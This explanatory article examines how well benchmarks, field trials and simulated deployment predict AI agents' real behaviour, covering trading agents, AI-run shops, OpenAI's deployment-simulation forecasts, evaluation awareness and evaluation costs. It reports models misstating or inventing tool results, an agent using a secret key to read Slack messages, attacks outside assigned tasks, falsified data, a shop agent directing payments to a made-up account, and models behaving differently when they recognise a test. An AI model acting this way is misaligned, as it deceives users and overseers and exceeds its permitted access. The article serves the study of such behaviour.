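Trading results are easy to measure. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage two kinds of portfolio at live prices for 50 days. One held 15 US shares and funds, and the other held contracts on ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether the US would enter a recession. At each step, the agent saw prices, news and its current holdings, and decided what percentage to put into each asset or keep in cash.

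Models with high ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) did not earn better returns. Yu and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between static evaluation and real-world competence. LMArena is not strictly a static benchmark, because its ratings come from people's votes. A more serious problem with the conclusion is that 50 days of returns may be very weak evidence of competence.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much returns depend on luck, using a backtest in which agents trade through a replay of past prices and news. Six models each chose among 56 large US companies once every five trading days. Returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points between two runs of the same model that varied only in the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In the 2026 market, the best model beat the worst by 8.7 points.

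If the random variation in scores is normally distributed, an average difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. The best and worst of six equally good models would then score about 12 points apart after one run each, or about 8 points apart if each score were the average of two runs. A ranking based on one run per model could therefore be almost entirely random.

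### Why luck hides a correlation

Suppose that a model's return is $O = K + L$, where $K$ is the part due to lasting differences between models and $L$ is luck, which is unrelated to $K$ and to any test score. For a static score $S$,

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,O)=\mathrm{corr}(S,K)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{\mathrm{Var}(K)+\mathrm{Var}(L)}}.$$

The square root, which is at most 1, is the highest correlation with returns that any test can have. It falls toward zero as luck accounts for more of the variation in returns. At zero, even a perfect measure of trading skill would not correlate with returns, and neither would the same models' returns in a second run.

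If luck has a standard deviation of 4.6 points and lasting differences between models have one of 2 points, the highest correlation we could expect between any static score and returns is 0.40. A score that had a correlation of 0.7 with the lasting differences would have an expected correlation of only 0.28 with returns. In a study of 21 models, a measured correlation must be about 0.43 or more to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so the study would fail to detect this quite useful score more than three times out of four.

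A short trading period makes this worse. Skill adds to returns roughly in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, so doubling the ratio of skill to luck requires a test four times as long. The trading period in Wang (2026) lasted 217 trading days, more than four times as long as LiveTradeBench's.

The agents may also have had little skill at choosing shares. Wang separated each return into the part that came from holding the market or a style of share, such as growth companies, and the part that came from choosing particular shares, called alpha. None of 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Market and style accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents' choices ranked, on average, at the 54th percentile among random shares from the same sector on the same day, where 50 is chance.

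This also complicates comparisons with static scores. Models differ in how much risk they take, and Yu and colleagues also found distinct investing styles. If highly rated models happened to hold more cash, they would look worse than the others when prices rose and better when prices fell. The sign of the correlation would then depend on which 50 days were chosen.

Wang tested small and mid-size models, so stronger ones may have more skill, and the amount of luck in LiveTradeBench may have been different. Nobody can rerun those 50 days to find out. A backtest can be repeated, but a model may have learned about the period in training. Without being shown any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how shares had moved during 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Live trading avoids this problem, but it gives only one course of events.

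LiveTradeBench shows that a high LMArena rating does not guarantee profit. It found no correlation between the two, but this is weak evidence that static scores fail to predict trading ability, because it would probably have found none even if they did predict it.

### Thousands of agents with the same model

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two much larger groups of agents that their laboratory ran. In February and March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded 12 memecoins (tokens people buy mainly to speculate) for 21 days. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B. The median account ended with about half its starting value, but 16% made a profit. A benchmark score could not have predicted which accounts would profit, because every agent had the same score.

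The second group contained between 500 and 599 agents, which traded from June to August, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. Their users set sliders for things like risk and frequency of trading. These settings and the rest of the scaffold had large effects:

- Each step up the risk slider increased leverage, the size of a bet relative to the money behind it, by 0.425 on average.
- The agents saw a list of the three contracts that had gained most. They chose the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although the two were otherwise alike.
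- One combination of strategy and trading frequency made up about 11% of the positions but 62% of the liquidations, in which the exchange closes a losing position by force.

The agents typically used 5x leverage in both calm and turbulent markets. For 45% of the positions they opened, they stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but they bet just as much on these as on the others. These positions were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2% for the others. Stating the danger probably didn't cause this, since agents may have been more likely to mention it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. But this is another case where describing a risk had no visible effect on what an agent did.

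The second group won 41% of its completed trades over four days in August, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The comparison was not controlled. The agents bet on rising prices more often than people did, so the market's direction over those days could explain part of the difference. But the simulated accounts left out some costs of real trading, which made the agents look better.

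Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models. They found no detectable difference in the quality of the decisions, but some model families repeated their own choices much more consistently than others. A test might predict that kind of difference even where it could not predict profit.

### A shop run by a model

The best-known field trials of agents in business provide the same kind of evidence as case reports in medicine, which describe single patients. Case reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether a treatment worked.

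In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent decided what to sell, set prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, while Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves. Andon Labs had already published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business, and the companies used the shop to test how well such results carried over to the physical world.

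The shop lost money. The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, it said it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. For two days it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

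Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in the next phase, after an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. However, the agent also received better instructions, a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. It had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Employees had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts. Nobody ran the new model with the old tools or the old model with the new ones, so it is unclear how well the models' higher benchmark scores predicted better shopkeeping.

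Some weaknesses remained. The agent was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. It also offered an employee work as a security guard at less than the minimum wage.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real store in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and that the founders said they did not expect a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after five months the store had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the model had cost to run, and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the store was down $62,000 after four months, so one of the two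 articles may have confused the money lost with the money remaining.

Luna's handling of staff is more informative than the accounts. It wrote an attendance policy when the store opened and later lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, and that it did so only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy. In July, when Luna ran on the newer Claude Fable 5, another employee opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. The newer model had not solved the problem, although one incident can't show whether it had become less common.

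People also prevented some failures. Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits, and stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. The store's results therefore reflect a model with human support, and a business without that support could do worse.

Unlike a real store, a simulation can be repeated. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version of the simulation, which lasts one simulated year and averages results over five runs per model. It adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, and draws on what happened in the real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders of Andon Labs want to use the store to find out what the agent can't handle and improve benchmarks, rather than to make money from retail.

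### Which gaps a better test could close

In METR's review, the same patches were run through the tests and graded by maintainers, so the results differed because the criteria for success differed. Benchmark designers can close this kind of gap without changing the tasks, for example by having maintainers grade a sample of the patches. The choice of criteria also matters when scoring an agent that runs a shop. Luna posted an employee's salary in a public channel and approved time off that left the store without staff. A score based on the bank balance would not reflect the first mistake, and would reflect the second only as a slightly worse month.

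Other failures arose under conditions that the tests had left out, such as customers who keep asking for discounts, or a policy that the agent has to remember for months. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an example from Andon Labs' café, where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. Designers can add such conditions once they know about them, but each one makes a test longer and more expensive. Real consequences are harder to imitate, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently. An Andon Labs founder gave this as a reason for moving to real businesses (AI Engineer, 2026).

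Changing a test cannot remove noise from the outcome it is meant to predict. With the figures used above for trading, researchers would need about 21 runs per model to raise the ceiling on the correlation from 0.40 to 0.89. A live trading test could run 21 copies of each model side by side, but they would all trade through the same market, so this would average out only the luck in the models' choices.

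An agent's behavior can be easier to measure than its returns. When Wang added a rule about keeping 30% in cash during uncertain markets to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, the portion of its portfolio in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. Six pairs were enough to detect this effect, although 91 runs had been too few to identify a model that could pick stocks.

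## Forecasts from simulated deployment, checked against production

Developers can measure how often an agent misbehaves in real use only after it has had the chance to do harm. OpenAI forecasts this rate before release by having the new model continue recorded conversations, a method called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues, all of whom work for OpenAI, made such forecasts for ChatGPT models and compared them with how the models behaved after release. Outsiders cannot check the results because the conversations are private.

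### Three complaints about ordinary safety tests

One argument for deployment-like testing is that ordinary tests cover too little, because somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. For example, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and had no category for it until it appeared.

Test prompts are also unrepresentative. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and the test was not meant to measure how common these failures are. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21.0% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content. In ordinary use, the order was reversed, with rates of 0.06% for harassment and 0.11% for sexual content.

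Finally, models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Replaying real conversations should help with all three problems, although it covers only what users already do.

### How the simulation works

The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and have the new model reply to a user's message in each, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
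2. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
3. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind. The share of simulated replies that the graders flag is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The main results therefore cover ordinary chat, where models sometimes use tools but rarely do long tasks.

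Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the replies, and for the dishonesty categories it also read the model's private reasoning.

The same graders judge both the forecast and the outcome. If they miss some kind of deception, it will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate. Graders can also raise false alarms, which OpenAI suspected explained some apparent rises in misbehaviour in GPT-5.5. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate should assume the worst.

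### What the forecasts got right

The simplest forecast is whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues made this forecast by comparing the new and old models' simulated rates, and again by comparing their scores on the Challenging Prompts, which could be used for nine of the 20 categories. Those nine categories gave 27 changes to predict over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

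The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremist content, where none of the models gave an unsafe reply to the Challenging Prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Harder prompts might fix this weakness. On the 14 smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts got nine right and the simulation got eight. Only four of the 13 larger changes came with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ran the simulations for the other nine after the models involved were already in use.

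The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts the same for rare and common behaviours. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

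A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

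### No better than assuming nothing changes

Before looking at GPT-5.4's behaviour in production, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The results did not support it. By their measure, the simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

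| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, a change that would matter to anyone using GPT-5.4 as an agent. But calculator hacking was 21 times as common in production as forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

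The simulation predicted the real rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, a developer can't know before release which rates will change. Choosing those categories afterwards also favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them.

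The average score also gives much more weight to common behaviours. Williams and colleagues score each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed number of cases. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the real rate is $\theta$, both small, the average penalty per reply compared with a perfect forecast is about

$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{p}-(\theta-p).$$

When a forecast is off by a given factor, the penalty is proportional to $\theta$. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremist content and 2.5 for made-up facts, but the penalty for made-up facts was about 40 times as large. This makes statistical sense, since common behaviours supply most of the data. But a developer may care more about an unexpected rise in extremist content, which hardly affects the score.

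Williams and colleagues made their first forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors that had both favoured the simulation. The table shows how the comparisons changed. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

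| Forecasts | Against the old rate | Against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with the errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts from before the release therefore did not clearly outperform either alternative method, and Williams and colleagues say the final result against the Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmation. The Challenging Prompts method was also a fairly weak comparison. To turn its test scores into forecast rates, they fitted a separate line for each category to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 11.4.

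### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with model $Y$. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was $r(5.4\to 5.2)$. Williams and colleagues later calculated $r(5.4\to 5.4)$, the rate when GPT-5.4 continues its own recorded conversations. In a perfect simulation, this would differ from the real rate only by chance.

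The mismatch was large for the behaviours with the worst forecasts, but replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's changed the rates much less. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product. They have since fixed this.

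The fix did not remove all the error. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations. The median rate was still off by a factor of 1.5, and some of the errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5.

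Rates also vary while a single model is in use. In a typical category, they differed more between weeks with the same model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. A forecast that is accurate for the first two weeks after release could therefore be wrong a month later. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

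### Rare and unknown failures

The simulation can find only failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

The search also has to detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that it finds anything that appears at least ten times. In the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, so it would almost certainly reach ten. The search found nothing new. As evidence that it works, the search also finds calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. But this is an easier test than finding a rarer or subtler failure, because OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking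 and it was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

One possible remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in a risky kind of conversation that makes up one in 1,000 of the total. It would then happen once in every 10,000 risky conversations. A simulation of 100,000 risky conversations would find about ten cases, and dividing that rate by 1,000 would recover the overall rate. But the developer would have to know which kinds of conversation are risky, and would have to search 100 million conversations to find that many risky ones.

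### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent deployments are harder to simulate than chat deployments because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files or other systems. Rebuilding all those systems is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 trajectories of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. This model had access to the original trajectory, so a command repeated from it returned the same result, including any errors. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, and it had a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

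To test realism, a judge (another language model) was shown the start of a trajectory with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell, it would choose the simulated ending half the time. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. Later system cards, with newer models and a newer judge, report 42% and 42.6%, so the judge could tell the endings apart slightly better than chance.

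A simulated tool can look real and still be wrong, for example by reporting success where the real command would have failed. A better check is whether the agent misbehaves as often in simulation as in real use. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding tasks in simulation, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used a simulated deployment to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of employees' use of the new model found an increase similar in size to the forecast, which is encouraging. However, some of the conversations in the simulation came from employees using an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on conversations with GPT-5.5.

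OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's trajectories and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could be about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, although it misbehaved less overall.

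Adversarial tests in the same card also favour Astra. One used extremely hard hacking problems, chosen to tempt models to cheat. Sol mounted substantial attacks on systems outside its task in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. In the simulation of ordinary work, serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.135% of Sol's trajectories and 0.063% of Astra's. A company could use either result to choose the better-behaved model, but only the simulation gives an idea of how many incidents to expect.

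### Whether models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether trajectories from its other runs came from tests or real use. For each type of traditional test, it classified between 98.9% and 100% of the trajectories as tests. The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and tests that OpenAI has never published. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, which is unsurprising because everything in them except the last reply was real.

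The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But a model that recognises a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues also looked for such thoughts in the model's reasoning. In tests designed to provoke deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote that its alignment was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% in real use. More general reasoning about being graded or monitored appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from these tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

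Newer models working as agents may detect simulations more easily. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original trajectories. Those trajectories came from a mixture of models, so Astra's reasoning might mention tests more often than theirs did, even in real use. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's difficulty in telling real endings from simulated ones, but the judge is an older model, and Astra may detect differences that it misses.

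According to a reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect that it is being tested, in both simulations and real use. An agent's ability to recover also matters most in these situations, so removing them to avoid suspicion would make a test less useful.

### Whether they behave differently because of it

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more in tests of honesty and caution than in competition problems. A model might behave honestly or cautiously only because it predicts that its behaviour will be checked, but there is no obvious reason why recognising a competition problem would change its answer.

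OpenAI states, in a post about models' reasoning on oversight, that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment tests on its o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams and colleagues also had monitors judge whether GPT-5.2's awareness of testing affected its decisions. The monitors found such effects more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, but they inferred causes from the model's written reasoning, which may leave out the real ones.

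Visible awareness does not account for Astra's advantage. When OpenAI counted only coding tasks where neither model showed awareness in its reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, similar to the 53% for all tasks. However, Astra could have recognised some simulations without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

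Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where it seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognized the simulation, the test would exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that models from other developers have acted outside their task after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

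Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found awareness of being tested in the reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the rates of awareness were high and Apollo had little time for testing.

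The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of being aware that it is being tested. Some of its scores on tests of dangerous biological knowledge fell slightly, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that it held back. But another outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area, and scores can fall for many reasons. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers would need to keep the task the same and change only the clues that it is a test, and none of these results comes from such an experiment.

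### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from recent private conversations.

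WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the graders couldn't read it either, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

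These figures come only from OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT, so they may be less useful for predicting how other developers' models behave. They also include few of the long, tool-using tasks that people now give to agents.

### A bank's simulated customers

Nubank's simulations of its customer-service agent use invented customers instead of recorded conversations, so the customer can react to what the agent says. *Screen Before You Serve* compares simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries in Brazil. It used 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version, and scored both with the same five automatic checks. Two of its authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

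Across the four versions, failure rates in simulation and real use had a correlation of 0.74. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which a language model played the customer without detailed planning, ranked the best version last. The result therefore depends on how developers build the simulation, and a poor one could mislead them.

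The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% in simulation. Seven experts who read 100 conversations without knowing their source correctly identified 77 as real or simulated. The simulation also overstated the worst version's failure rate, which was 55.6% in simulation and 43.7% in real use.

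Nubank does not need the rates to be exact, because it uses the simulation only to decide which versions to try on customers. When it developed a broader agent for managing cards, it simulated five versions. The best one passed customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the original version and 28.8% to 34.0% for the other three. *Screen Before You Serve* then reports two live trials:

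| Live trial | Customers served without asking for a human | Customer satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| New card-management agent against the old delivery agent | up 4.9 points | up 36.7 points |
| New model in the card-management agent against the model it replaced | up 8.8 points | no clear change (down 1.2) |

The satisfaction score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics. Nubank's trials showed large gains, but the first trial compared two agents that differed in many ways. The trials show that the agents that passed the simulation were good. Nubank did not try the rejected versions on customers, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse or how many of them were also good.

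The second trial is better evidence that simulation is useful, because Nubank chose the new model from 29 configurations after more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and it would have been impractical to try all of those configurations on customers. The simulation also showed that the chosen model failed a check on information retrieval 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. Before the live trial, developers reduced these failures by changing the prompt.

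With simulation, Nubank produced a new version of the agent every 4.4 days on average, compared with every 21.2 days for the earlier delivery agent. Some of the speedup could have come from experience with the earlier agent. The simulation tests only the agent's side of each tool call, so it can't reveal slow responses or faults in the bank's systems.

### The case for traditional tests

OpenAI describes simulated deployment as "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests and expert attempts to make a model misbehave. A million ordinary conversations may contain no attempt to plan a terrorist attack, but a test can include a thousand such attempts. The test doesn't measure how often people make these requests, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know what would happen if someone made one.

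Traditional tests are also better at preparing for new abilities. Old conversations show what people asked of old models, and people don't give an agent access to their bank account until it can use one. OpenAI wrote several tests of Astra after it finished training the model, including one that checked whether Astra would get around a safety reviewer that had just blocked its action. A sample of past conversations might contain few such situations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in models' abilities.

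Fixed tests make it easier to compare developers. Anyone can give the same questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas a simulation based on ChatGPT conversations would contain a different mixture of requests from one based on another company's conversations. If one company's users asked for more dangerous things, its model could look worse even if it behaved better on every kind of request. WildChat could provide a common set of conversations, but the forecasts would be less accurate.

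Public fixed tests are also easier to reproduce. Outside researchers can rerun SWE-bench, and several have found mistakes in it. With deployment simulation, outsiders have to trust the developer's choice of conversations, its graders and its account of the outcome. Outsiders can't rerun private fixed tests such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts either, and OpenAI warns that changes to its policies, graders and data make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

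Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, which gives outsiders some protection because a developer can't quietly change a forecast it has already published. Readers can see how much the results depended on revisions because Williams and colleagues recorded them. Developers could register forecasts from traditional tests in the same way. The comparison with the Challenging Prompts did this for only nine categories, all about harmful content, so it doesn't show how well a good traditional test could forecast dishonesty about tools.

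## What deployment-like evaluation costs, and when it is worth paying for

Tests that resemble real use cost far more than static ones. *PACE* estimates the cost of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. A static question costs between $0.004 and $0.12, usually about a cent. An agent task costs $0.38 on GAIA, $0.98 on SWT-bench, $1.19 on SWE-bench Verified and $1.89 on SWE-bench Multimodal. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified therefore costs about $595, while 100 typical static questions cost about $1.

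Newer models can cost more to evaluate. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for one pass over SWE-bench Verified with three leading models. GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with a Claude model, so a budget based on one model can be wrong by a factor of ten for another.

Measuring reliability takes more than one pass through a benchmark. The protocol that Rabanser and colleagues used takes at least 12, because it includes repeats, rewordings, faults and format changes. Twelve passes through SWE-bench Verified would cost $7,140 at Sonnet 4.5's prices.

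The cost also grows with the number of models and benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running that whole evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000.

### Tasks that take hours

Long tasks are the most expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate analysis or reproducing an experiment, with up to three hours for each. The average cost was $48 per task. Running the whole set cost between $285, with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581, with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $5,200 and solved or nearly solved 32 tasks, compared with 37 for Astra. These estimates use list prices without the discounts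 providers often give for repeated input, so actual bills could be lower.

Most of the spending was on tasks the models failed. Astra cost an average of $664 on each task it did not solve and $101 on each one it did. Later steps cost more because each step sends the model a longer history. Across all models, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the successes. Stopping after one hour would have saved 82% of the money, but it would have missed 42% of the successes. It would also have ranked Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth, because that model works slowly and often succeeds late.

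A tight limit on computing can have the same effect. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, an agent could use. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of security tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Extra tokens made no difference on a test of health questions. A low limit therefore saves money safely on some tests but badly underestimates agents on others, and testers may not know which until they have tried a higher limit.

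### What a larger test buys

More tasks make a success rate more precise. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, and the $n$ tasks in the test are a random sample of the work that matters, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks, a 500-task test has a margin of error of 4 points. The corrected τ-bench airline set has only 26 tasks, so its margin is 18 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so a margin of 1 point would take about 8,100 tasks and cost $9,600 at $1.19 each. Even the $30,581 test of Astra measures its success rate only to within about 11 points, so Astra's five-task lead over Sol could be due to chance.

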